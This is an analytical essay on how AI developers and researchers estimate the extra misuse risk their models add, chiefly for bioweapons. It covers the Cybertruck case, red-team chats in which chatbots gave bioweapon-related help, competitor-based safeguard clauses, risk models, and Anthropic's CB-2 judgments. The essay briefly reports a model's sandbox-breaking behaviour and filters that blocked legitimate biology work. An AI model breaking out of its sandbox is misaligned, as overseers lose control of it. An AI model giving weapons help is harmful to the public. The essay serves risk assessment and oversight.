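The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) found experts divided. Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University saw nothing that Livelsberger couldn't have found elsewhere, though he said he would worry if a chatbot had supplied hard-to-get information about a biological weapon. David Gunkel of Northern Illinois University said people could have asked the same question about public libraries decades ago, but he thought a chatbot differed from a search engine in speed and interface. When a reporter asked ChatGPT the same 22 questions Livelsberger had, it answered 21 in detail, and the exercise took less than eight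 minutes.

If each question had taken ten minutes to answer with a search engine, Livelsberger would have spent just under four hours instead of eight minutes. The proportional saving is large, but a man prepared to die for his plan would be very unlikely to have abandoned it to avoid a few hours of searching. The same proportional saving could matter much more in a project that takes months of research, because many people would give up before the end. *Two misuses of popular AI tools spark the question* (Lazzaro, 2025) makes the general point that "friction", the effort a task demands, is sometimes useful.

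To find out whether ChatGPT made a difference, investigators would most need his chat history, including ChatGPT's answers. They could then compare the answers with what he bought and did, to see whether he changed his plan after reading them. About a week after the explosion, Lazzaro noted that the public knew roughly what ChatGPT had been asked but not what it had answered. The reporter's test is only a rough substitute for the chat history, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently on another day.

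They would also need to know what Livelsberger could already do. He was a Green Beret, a member of the US Army's special forces, and had deployed twice to Afghanistan, so he may have known more about the subject than most people who might ask the same questions. His other searches would matter too, because ChatGPT probably helped him if he had looked for the answers elsewhere and failed, but probably didn't if he had already found them. They would also need to know what set off the explosion, since advice that played no part in it can't have made it more likely. Nearly a week later, officials still weren't sure of the cause.

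A controlled trial with harmless questions and people of similar military experience could provide the missing comparison. Without one, the public evidence suggests that ChatGPT saved him some time and that he probably would have carried out the attack without it.

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Review-Journal that if OpenAI's models provide dangerous information against the company's wishes, this is bad in itself, because the company's controls aren't working. She could be right even if Livelsberger gained nothing, since the same controls might fail when somebody asks for something much harder to find.

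### What the biosecurity testers found

In April 2026 the same argument arose over biology. Experts who test chatbots for AI companies shared more than a dozen conversations with The New York Times for *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). Many came from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. All three companies involved said the chats didn't contain enough detail to let someone cause harm, but they defended individual examples in different ways.

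| Company | Its defence of particular chats | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | The information was public and not harmful | How long people take to find it without AI, and whether they recognise it |
| Anthropic | Plausible text is very different from what someone would need to act | Whether people can follow advice of that quality on a harmless task |
| OpenAI | The example did not "meaningfully increase" anyone's ability to do harm | A comparison of people with and without the model |

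Only Google's defence relied on the information being public. That defence could be true and the uplift could still be large, for the reasons Götting gives. OpenAI's defence is the most relevant, but it is a claim about the result of a comparison, and the company didn't cite a comparison for the chat in question.

The testers had no comparison either. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one chatbot had alarmed him by "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". A list of public sources would miss this kind of help, but what surprised Relman might be obvious to an attacker who had spent months planning. The paper also showed the transcripts to seven outside experts. One of them, Jens Kuhn, thought that chats about logistics could help skilled biologists refine their plans. His opinion is informed, but he couldn't tell from a transcript how well those biologists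 would have planned without the chatbot.

OpenAI used the public-information argument again in a case from India. Police in Gujarat arrested a physician in August 2025 and accused him of trying to extract a toxin for an attack. An investigator said that he sought advice from ChatGPT and from AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information already accessible online. Much the same evidence is missing as in the Las Vegas case, and the physician's training makes it even harder to guess what he would have managed alone.

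### Ten small steps

So far the comparison has been with search engines and libraries, but the public can now also use last year's AI models. Their answers have become part of what is "already available", so a developer can argue that a new model adds little to what the old ones provide.

If an attacker starts with a 1% chance of success and each new model makes success 10% more likely than the one before, the chance reaches about 2.6% after ten models (1% × 1.1¹⁰), even though no single increase looks alarming.

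| Models released | Attacker's chance of success | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | – | – |
| 1 | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 1.46% | 10% | 46% |
| 8 | 2.14% | 10% | 114% |
| 10 | 2.59% | 10% | 159% |

A developer that worries only about increases of 15% or more would approve all ten models. If it compared each model with the starting point instead, it would notice the problem at the second release. After twenty releases, the chance would be almost seven times the original.

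Trials would miss the small steps too. If 6% of people succeed with the old model and 6.6% with the new one, researchers would need roughly 26,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need only about 160 per group to detect the whole rise over ten steps, from 6% to about 15.6%. So a developer that tests each model only against the last will almost always be able to report no significant difference.

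In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk. Its main concern is open models, which a company can't take back.

The post *marginal risk is bs* points out that a developer can make each increase in risk look smaller, without slowing down, by releasing models more often. An increase of 21% becomes two increases of 10%. As a possible remedy, the post mentions a limit on how fast risk may rise, but its author hadn't seen anyone propose one for AI. The post also argues that ten companies each adding 1% a month would together add 10%. This is too pessimistic for misuse if the companies' models are interchangeable, because an attacker who has one gains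 little from the other nine.

### Comparing a release with a model nobody can use

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on AI releases, raised a further concern when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8. In its safety assessment, Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Mythos, which it had not released to everyone, was more capable, and gave this as a reason to skip some of the manual testing. Mowshowitz worried that a developer could hold back one model because it is too dangerous, then cite it to justify taking fewer precautions with another. He didn't think this had happened with Opus 4.8, because he believed Anthropic had found Mythos acceptable in every area except cyber.

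Whether the comparison is fair depends on what the developer learned about the stronger model. If thorough tests showed that the stronger model gave attackers little help, a weaker one will probably give them little as well. But if the developer held the stronger model back because it was dangerous, it can't be part of attackers' baseline, because they don't have it. A weaker model could then add a great deal to what they can do.

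### If a rival has already released it

Developers also compare their models with competitors' models. Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to such comparisons, explicitly or implicitly. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

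OpenAI's version lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that its own change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI (2026) says the framework containing this clause is still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

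Anthropic's 2025 policy said the company might lower its safeguards in a similar situation, because its own models would add little risk. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. Anthropic has since replaced that policy, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, writes in *responsible scaling policy v3* that the policy had always allowed the company to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

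There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If an equally capable model with no safeguards is free to download, an attacker can use that one, and strict safeguards elsewhere mostly inconvenience other people. But Williams and colleagues show that this holds only if attackers know about the unsafe model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. They consider the last condition unlikely to be met because different models have different strengths. A developer would also need to know how capable its rival's model is and how well that model's safeguards work, when even its own models are hard to assess.

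Meta's framework had a stricter test, under which a model was critically dangerous only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Suppose two companies release models that are equally good at helping an attacker. The attacker could succeed with either, so neither model counts as critically dangerous, even though the attacker would have failed if neither had been released. Williams and colleagues compare the reasoning behind these clauses to the case of a worker who develops a fatal disease after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have become ill without exposure at that mine, but some courts would hold all five owners liable.

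### A fixed baseline or a current one?

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes between two baselines, a world without modern AI, such as one with 2023 technology, and the most dangerous models already available. It found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

A current baseline is the right one for estimating what a particular release will change. In the example of ten steps, withholding the tenth model would keep the attacker's chance at about 2.4% instead of letting it rise to 2.6%. If the earlier models remain available, the tenth developer controls only that difference.

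A fixed baseline is better for deciding whether AI as a whole has become too dangerous, and whether governments should strengthen other defences. Measured against it, the attacker's chance has risen by about 1.6 percentage points. If every developer counts only its own contribution, nobody is responsible for most of that increase.

Developers could report both figures, although a control arm without AI is becoming harder to arrange. Anthropic has moved partway towards reporting total risk. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's periodic risk reports are supposed to be candid about models that pose a risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from models competitors have already released.

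Reporting the combined risk doesn't reduce it, so *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* also recommends that developers prepare ways to lower it before it becomes unacceptable. A single company can do only part of this, because if it withdrew its own model, attackers could still use other companies' models.

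## How does a gain on a task become an estimate of risk?

To report how much risk its models add, a developer has to turn a result such as "beginners were 1.4 times as likely to succeed" into a number of attacks or deaths. Most published attempts use a chain of multiplications:

expected harm in a year = people with intent × chance that each one tries × chance that every stage succeeds × harm from a success

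A laboratory trial provides evidence about only one part of this chain, the chance of success at some of the stages. The rest has to come from historical cases, surveys and educated guesses.

### Multiplying the stages

Suppose 100 people want to carry out an attack and one in ten of them tries each year. An attack has four stages, and each attempt has a 20% chance of passing each one. If the stages are independent, the chance of succeeding is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Ten attempts a year would then produce a success about once every 60 years. If a success kills 1,000 people, the expected harm is 16 deaths a year, although nobody dies in almost every year.

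| Effect of AI | Chance of finishing | Compared with no AI | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 1 | 16 |
| Success 1.4 times as likely at one stage | 0.22% | 1.4 | 22 |
| Success 1.4 times as likely at every stage | 0.61% | 3.8 | 61 |
| Any gain, but another stage is impossible | 0% | – | 0 |

A modest gain at every stage therefore matters much more than the same gain at one, but the uncertainty multiplies too. Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.4 had an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the same unknown ratio applied at all four stages, the interval for the whole project would run from about 0.3 to 47, which is too wide to plan around.

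The last row of the table is reliable only if "impossible" is accurate. If the chance at that stage is really 1 in 10,000 and AI raises it to 1 in 100, the total risk rises a hundredfold. A trial of ordinary size would probably record no successes at that stage with or without AI, so it would miss the change.

### When the same people pass every stage

The calculation also assumes that people who pass one stage are no more likely than others to pass the next. In practice, some people are good at every stage, as the few who completed all of Active Site's core tasks seem to have been.

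Suppose that one attacker in ten is skilled and has an 80% chance at each stage, while the other nine have about a 13% chance. The average at each stage is still 20%, but a randomly chosen attacker now has a 4.1% chance of finishing, because the skilled tenth finish about 41% of the time. Multiplying the averages gives 0.16%, which understates the risk by a factor of 26.

It also gives the wrong answer about uplift.

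| Who gains from AI | Average success at one stage | Increase that multiplying the averages predicts | True increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unskilled, by 1.4 times | 20% to 24.8% | 2.4 times | 1.02 times |
| The skilled, from 80% to 95% | 20% to 21.5% | 1.3 times | 2 times |

A researcher who tested each stage separately would worry about the gain in the first row, which hardly affects the risk. They would almost certainly miss the gain in the second row, which doubles the risk, because detecting a rise from 20% to 21.5% would take more than 11,000 people in each group. The solution is to have the same people attempt the whole project and count how many finish. This would also reveal any difficulty in joining the stages together, a problem that held back several historical programmes and that the simple chain leaves out.

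### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones?

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a chain of steps to ask whether the greater danger comes from the many actors with few resources or the few with a lot. They assumed that the number of actors falls steeply as their power rises, and that an actor's chance of passing each step follows an S-shaped curve. The chance is close to zero for the weakest actors, rises quickly for those in between, and is close to one for the strongest.

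They found that if an attack or accident happened, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But weak actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of required steps falls. Suppose, for example, that 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, and 10 powerful actors each have a 90% chance.

| Steps | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors |
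|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.3 |

Each extra step removes nine in ten of the remaining weak actors but only one in ten of the strong ones. An AI system that did an entire step for its user would leave the user fewer steps to complete, so it could change which actors are most dangerous as well as the total danger.

Sandberg and Nelson (2020) found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mostly determines who can succeed. Montague (2023) builds on this, stressing that one very difficult step could overturn conclusions about which actors matter. Montague also summarises the 2020 paper as finding that graduate students and amateur biologists together pose most of the danger. That is close to the opposite of the paper's own abstract, in which the claim holds only if the chain of steps is short.

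### What forecasters expect

Some researchers skip the chain and ask people to estimate the risk directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI had matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

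Most participants thought that AI would not reach that level until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was now five times their earlier estimate. But later that year, Parry and colleagues, who work with the same institute, surveyed a different group, and the median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. Perhaps the first group had pictured a much more capable AI than o3. Whatever the reason, a forecast that depends on a benchmark score can become outdated as soon as a model reaches that score.

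In the later survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After learning that Active Site had found no clear benefit from AI, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median fell to 0.2%. The forecasts moved closer together, but by then participants had seen one another's answers, so the agreement is weak evidence that the forecasts were right.

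Parry and colleagues also asked people how their forecasts would change if a repeat of the trial had a different result. If 25% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of the internet-only group, the median forecast would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. In a simple chain, five times the success should mean five times the risk, but the forecast only slightly more than doubled. Both answers are consistent with about a third of the risk depending on beginners' laboratory skill. The rest might come from trained people or from laboratory accidents, which counted as human-caused in the survey.

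Safeguards had a large effect on the 2025 forecasts. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a certain virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% with stronger protection against misuse of the models and a legal duty on DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. The experts evidently thought that controls on materials would still work when skill was no longer scarce.

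### A model with six factors

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considered only individuals and groups of up to five who try to start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He split the risk into six factors and estimated each separately: the number of people with enough education and money, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, the chance that they would try in a given year, the chance that a release would become an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

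He then imagined an AI system that enabled an extra 10% of STEM graduates to do the laboratory work and helped people write plans that experts rated satisfactory on RAND's nine-point scale.

| Righetti's estimate | Without this AI | With it, before new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People who could do it | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 13%) |
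| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (about 1,200 to 305,000) |

Righetti estimates that the number of capable people rises about elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because he thinks the newly capable people are less likely to try than those with doctorates in laboratory biology. Multiplying his central estimates by hand gives the same sevenfold increase.

| Changes included | Risk compared with the baseline |
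|---|---|
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 2.9 times |
| Success also doubles for people with doctorates and rises tenfold for everyone else | 4.2 times |
| People without doctorates also become twice as willing to try | 7 times |

Righetti's imagined trial could produce only the result in the first row. The other changes are his judgments about what else would follow. They are reasonable, since an AI that can teach a beginner would probably help an expert too, and more people may attempt something that seems achievable. But more than half of the final estimate depends on them.

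Righetti's sevenfold increase includes no gain from better attack plans. He assumed that people who passed the laboratory stage only with AI's help would be less able than those who could already pass it, and that this would roughly cancel out the help they got with planning. This is the problem of shared skill again, and he made a rough adjustment for it without measuring it.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Their median estimates were somewhat lower than Righetti's, with the annual risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. They had read Righetti's estimates before giving their own, so the similarity is not independent confirmation, and on some factors one reviewer's range did not overlap with another's. The uncertainty also grew with each step of the estimate, with the reviewers' typical range covering a factor of about 10 for the number of people, 100 for the chance of an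 epidemic and 1,000 for the expected deaths.

With ranges that wide, the median understates expected harm, because a small chance of an enormous disaster raises the average. If the uncertainty about deaths in the AI scenario follows the usual skewed, log-normal distribution, the average is roughly four times the median. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention should use the average.

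Cyber researchers have built similar models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then estimate how evidence such as a benchmark score should change each factor in that risk. A computer draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a range for the total. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method and separates three kinds of uplift: a better chance that an attack succeeds, more attacks, and the ability to hit larger or better-defended targets. If AI increased each by half, total harm would rise to about 3.4 times its original level, and a trial that measured only success rates would miss most of the increase. Cyberattacks are common enough for researchers to compare such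 estimates with later attacks.

### Can anyone check these numbers?

Nobody can do the same for deliberate epidemics. Fifty years without one would be 93% likely if the annual risk were 0.15% and 59% likely if it were 1.05%. The historical record therefore gives little basis for choosing between Righetti's two scenarios, even though the annual risk is seven times as high in the second.

Extrapolating from smaller attacks doesn't solve the problem. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* relies on earlier findings that an attack with ten times as many deaths is about three times less likely, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.5. Extending this pattern to attacks that kill more than 5 billion people gives a chance of 0.0014% per attack, but an exponent of 0.6 would make that chance about nine times smaller. Data on a few small attacks can't distinguish between the two exponents,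 and there is little reason to expect one pattern to hold from a single death to billions.

The chain is more useful for comparisons than for absolute numbers. If two estimates share the same guess about how many people want to cause an epidemic, an error in that guess cancels out of the ratio between them. This helps a developer compare two safeguards, but not decide whether either reduces risk enough to be worth using.

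Intent is probably the most disputed factor. David Manheim, who told Transformer that most people "don't want to do terrorism", thinks the first question is why there is so little terrorism. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University says that having the skills to use a biological weapon doesn't necessarily make someone want to use one. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues instead that attacks have been rare mostly because of technical limits, and that many people would be motivated if the technology were widely available.

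The large number of trained biologists who never attack anyone is good evidence that intent is rare among them, but weaker evidence about people who would never spend years earning a doctorate. Rare intent lowers the risk, but doubling the chance of success still doubles whatever risk there is. Intent and the chance of success also affect each other. In Righetti's model, about 16% of those who put in one month of effort would continue for six months, and about 8% for a year. If AI shortened a year's work to six months, twice as many people would last long enough to finish, even if nobody became more skilled or more hostile.

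The chain also leaves out the harm from failed attempts. A beginner who fails could still infect other people by accident, and a group that gives up on one weapon may turn to another, as Aum Shinrikyo did when it switched from biological agents to nerve gas. In the example with ten attempts a year, if each failure killed one person on average, failures would add about 10 deaths to the 16 from successes. An AI system that encouraged more people to try, without making them any better at it, would increase this harm even though a trial would correctly find no uplift.

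### A little help for many, or more for a few

Righetti's figures also allow a rough comparison between novices and trained people. He estimates that about 150,000 people worldwide have both a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money, while about 220 million others have the money alone. But he puts a trained person's chance of succeeding in the laboratory at 20%, compared with 1% for other science graduates and 0.1% for everyone else. He also assumes that trained people are 10 to 30 times as likely to try. The table shows how much this last assumption affects the comparison.

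| | With Righetti's rates of intent | If everyone were equally likely to try |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the baseline risk from people with doctorates | 74% | 16% |
| Added risk if everyone else became 1.4 times as likely to succeed | 10% | 34% |
| Added risk if people with doctorates became twice as likely to succeed | 74% | 16% |

With Righetti's rates, a moderate gain for a few experts is much more dangerous than a small gain for everyone else, but with equal rates it is less dangerous. Righetti describes the evidence on intent as weak and says that experts disagree about it, so neither set of rates is clearly right. A very large gain for novices would matter with either set, since raising graduates' success from 1% to 11% nearly triples the risk even with his rates. A trial with beginners could detect a gain of that size, but it would miss a moderate gain for experts.

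Both columns leave out larger groups and governments. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes an article by Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the American defence agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, and Cassidy Nelson, co-author of the 2020 risk-chain paper. They argue that companies and researchers focus too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and leave the threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". This fits the 2020 paper's finding that powerful actors dominate as long as the chain is long.

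## Where do developers and governments draw the line?

Hersman and Nelson's complaint about the "lone wolf virus terrorist" applies less to developers' written policies than to their published trials. Anthropic and OpenAI each have one level for help to people with modest training and a higher one for help developing new weapons. A developer's obligations depend on which level a model reaches, so the exact wording of each level matters.

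Anthropic calls its levels CB-1 and CB-2, where CB stands for chemical and biological. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them. The weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

A model reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that a well-resourced team could then take such a weapon from design to use without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, "a small number" could mean hundreds, and the team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programmes.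 The harm must be at least comparable to that of COVID-19.

The table compares these levels with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) and Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025).

| Level | Who gets the help | What the help must do | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Significantly help them make or obtain and use a known weapon | Catastrophic, with no number |
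| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Replace a world-leading specialist in developing a new weapon | Like COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Meaningfully help them create a known threat | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, in the framework as a whole |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enable a highly dangerous new threat, or do the whole job without people | As above |
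| Google DeepMind, first CBRN level | Actors with low to medium resources | Give uplift in a set of reference scenarios | Extra expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta, critical | Depends on the scenario | Uniquely enable an attacker to carry out the scenario | A catastrophic outcome |

The baselines differ too. OpenAI compares its High level with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, while Anthropic compares CB-2 with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so any help it could give counts towards OpenAI's level but is already included in Anthropic's baseline. Both companies use a fixed year, which prevents a series of small increases from escaping notice. Meta compares with a world that lacks one particular model, which allows a series of small increases to go unnoticed.

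CB-1 has no stated year and no numerical definition of "significantly" or "catastrophic". An assessor could therefore accept every result in Active Site's laboratory trial and still not know whether a ratio of 1.4 counts as significant help.

### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had filters that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant filters lifted, and only a few trusted partners could use it. In their system card, Anthropic (2026) judged the unfiltered model against each level.

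Anthropic had not ruled out CB-1 for several earlier models, so it would put a stronger model at that level "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". It found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model reached CB-1, but the model could save even experts substantial time and combine knowledge from different fields. Anthropic therefore treated it as CB-1 and applied its ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, vetting of users who want an exemption, and security against theft of the model's weights.

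CB-2 was much harder. The strongest evidence that the model had reached it came from a harmless planning exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the others were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI.

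Anthropic inferred that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That is possible, but if all six teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team also had the model, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have won without it. The estimate of 40 to 95 days was the graders' opinion, made without a comparison group.

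Two other results supported the same conclusion. Mythos 5 did best of the models tested on a prediction task involving a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and it handled misleading training data better than its predecessors had. Several experts who questioned the model said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

However, five three-person teams used the model to plan catastrophic scenarios, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. The model rarely offered ideas that reviewers considered new. It proposed complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and it carried out plans even after identifying flaws in them. Anthropic added that AI systems usually do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and that getting the best scientific work from a model still takes expertise in both science and language models.

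Some of these weaknesses are stronger evidence that a beginner would fail than that the model fell short of CB-2, because the team in the CB-2 definition already has good scientists, who could catch some of the model's mistakes and simplify its designs. A lack of new ideas is stronger evidence against CB-2, which is about new weapons. But Anthropic could not test whether any of the designs would work, so both the encouraging and the worrying results depended on reviewers' opinions of documents.

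The company concluded that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 but "near the border", and called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought the unfiltered model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both can be true because CB-2 requires the model to replace the missing expertise for the whole job. If a project needs five kinds of rare specialist and a model can replace three, the team must still recruit the other two, so the model is below the line even though it makes the project much easier.

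Anthropic then went beyond what a CB-1 verdict required. It added filters to Fable 5 that restricted advanced biology research, and it set up a scheme to give vetted scientists access to the unfiltered model. This is close to what its policy prescribes for CB-2, where existing protections are extended to a wider range of uses. A CB-2 verdict would also have called for the company to identify the most worrying routes to harm and advise policymakers on detecting them early.

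The verdict mattered more for theft, because Anthropic recommends that every leading developer whose models reach CB-2 make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause such harm, even by stealing the weights. But Anthropic conceded that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting at the unfiltered model's biological capabilities, which would have made that argument hard to make. Anthropic does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, but a finding that Mythos 5 had crossed the CB-2 threshold would have made obvious the gap between what it recommends and what it could argue for its own model.

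### A clarification or a higher bar?

Version 3.3 of the policy introduced the wording of CB-2 on 26 May 2026, only weeks before Anthropic applied it to Mythos 5.

| | Version 3.1 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, such as one with recent PhDs |
| Help | Significant help to make or obtain and use a weapon | Replacing a world-leading specialist across the whole job |
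| Harm | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) said it had revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". Two days after the change, in the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic called it a clarification of what the earlier threshold had meant. The company believed its arguments that past models fell below the old threshold would also hold for the new one.

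Mowshowitz disagreed. He thought "revision" was the honest word for Anthropic's change and called the new threshold strictly harder to reach. The old wording counted any significant help, while the new one counts only help that replaces the very best experts. In his view, this treats one barrier as the only one. He argued that a well-funded state might manage with second-tier virologists and might not need a model that could help with every stage. He understood why a company might choose the new standard, but he thought it was too high.

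He was right about the kind of help required, but "strictly harder" leaves out the change in the last row of the table. A model that enabled a team to make a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would not have met the old threshold, which required far greater harm, but it could meet the new one. The new threshold therefore requires more help but less harm, and which change matters more depends on the model.

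For Mythos 5, the change in the help required probably mattered more. Anthropic thought the model could speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". That seems close to the old wording, which described significant help to a team with expert backing. Whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold then depends on whether the resulting weapons could have done far more harm than COVID-19. When the wording changed, Mowshowitz hoped that Anthropic would say so if Opus 4.8 crossed the old threshold but not the new one. A developer that changes a definition shortly before a close decision could easily publish the result under both versions.

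### How it judged later models

Anthropic has followed the same pattern since June. It considered Claude Sonnet 5 to be of limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, and was less sure how much it helps people who already have expertise. It treated Claude Opus 5, released in July, as CB-1 but not CB-2. In September it also treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 and gave it the same biological and chemical protections as Opus 5.

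Claude Mythos 5.1, a stronger model than Mythos 5, was also judged to be below CB-2. MCNAIR independently reviewed the public evidence for that decision and noted that it depended heavily on exercises with human experts. Outsiders can't easily repeat such exercises to check the decision. The reviewers knew of no automated CB-2 test newer than one in the May 2026 card for Opus 4.8.

Filters based on these judgements affect many people who have good reasons to ask. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that measures such as aggressive filtering of biology came at substantial cost to Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to Opus 5. In early testing it blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and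 Anthropic considers the new filters equally robust. If they are, many of Fable 5.1's refusals did not improve safety.

A threshold protects people only if the safeguards attached to it are working. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's biological filters did not cover its exchanges with contractors for 11 months. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report, where it also downgraded its February verdict. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, but in this part of its work the company failed to enforce a threshold it had set correctly.

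### Where the numbers come from

The 2025 system cards included numerical cut-offs as well as verbal definitions. For the written trial of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic used simple risk models to set two limits on the ratio of scores with the model to scores without it. A ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk.

A developer can derive a limit like this by working backwards through the chain of multiplications. Suppose the expected harm without AI is 16 deaths a year and the developer would accept no more than 45. The maximum ratio is then 45 divided by 16, or about 2.8. If the baseline were actually 5 deaths a year, the limit would be 9, and if it were 50, the risk would be unacceptable even without AI. The limit therefore depends heavily on the estimate of baseline risk, which can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.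 The calculation also assumes that doubling someone's marks doubles their chance of success, which is unlikely for a plan that one serious mistake can ruin.

Later in 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 in a trial with experts, below a cut-off of 2. The trial was so small that the score could have been above the cut-off if one participant had done slightly better.

Other cut-offs are based on human performance. Anthropic considers a score on the Virology Capabilities Test notable if it matches the experts' average of 22.1%. Mythos 5 scored 56%, but Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had all scored at least 47%, so the cut-off no longer distinguishes between recent models. For a biological sequence design task, the company sets one mark at the 75th percentile of 57 human participants and a higher one at the best participant's score. Mythos 5's average design score passed the lower mark.

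The threshold on two long virology planning tasks is 80%. Mythos 5 scored 91% on one and 77% on the other, where the older Opus 4.7 had scored 82%. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had written shorter answers and left out small steps that earned points, and did not believe the model had become less capable. A company that relied on the threshold alone would have treated the stronger model as safer because its answers were shorter.

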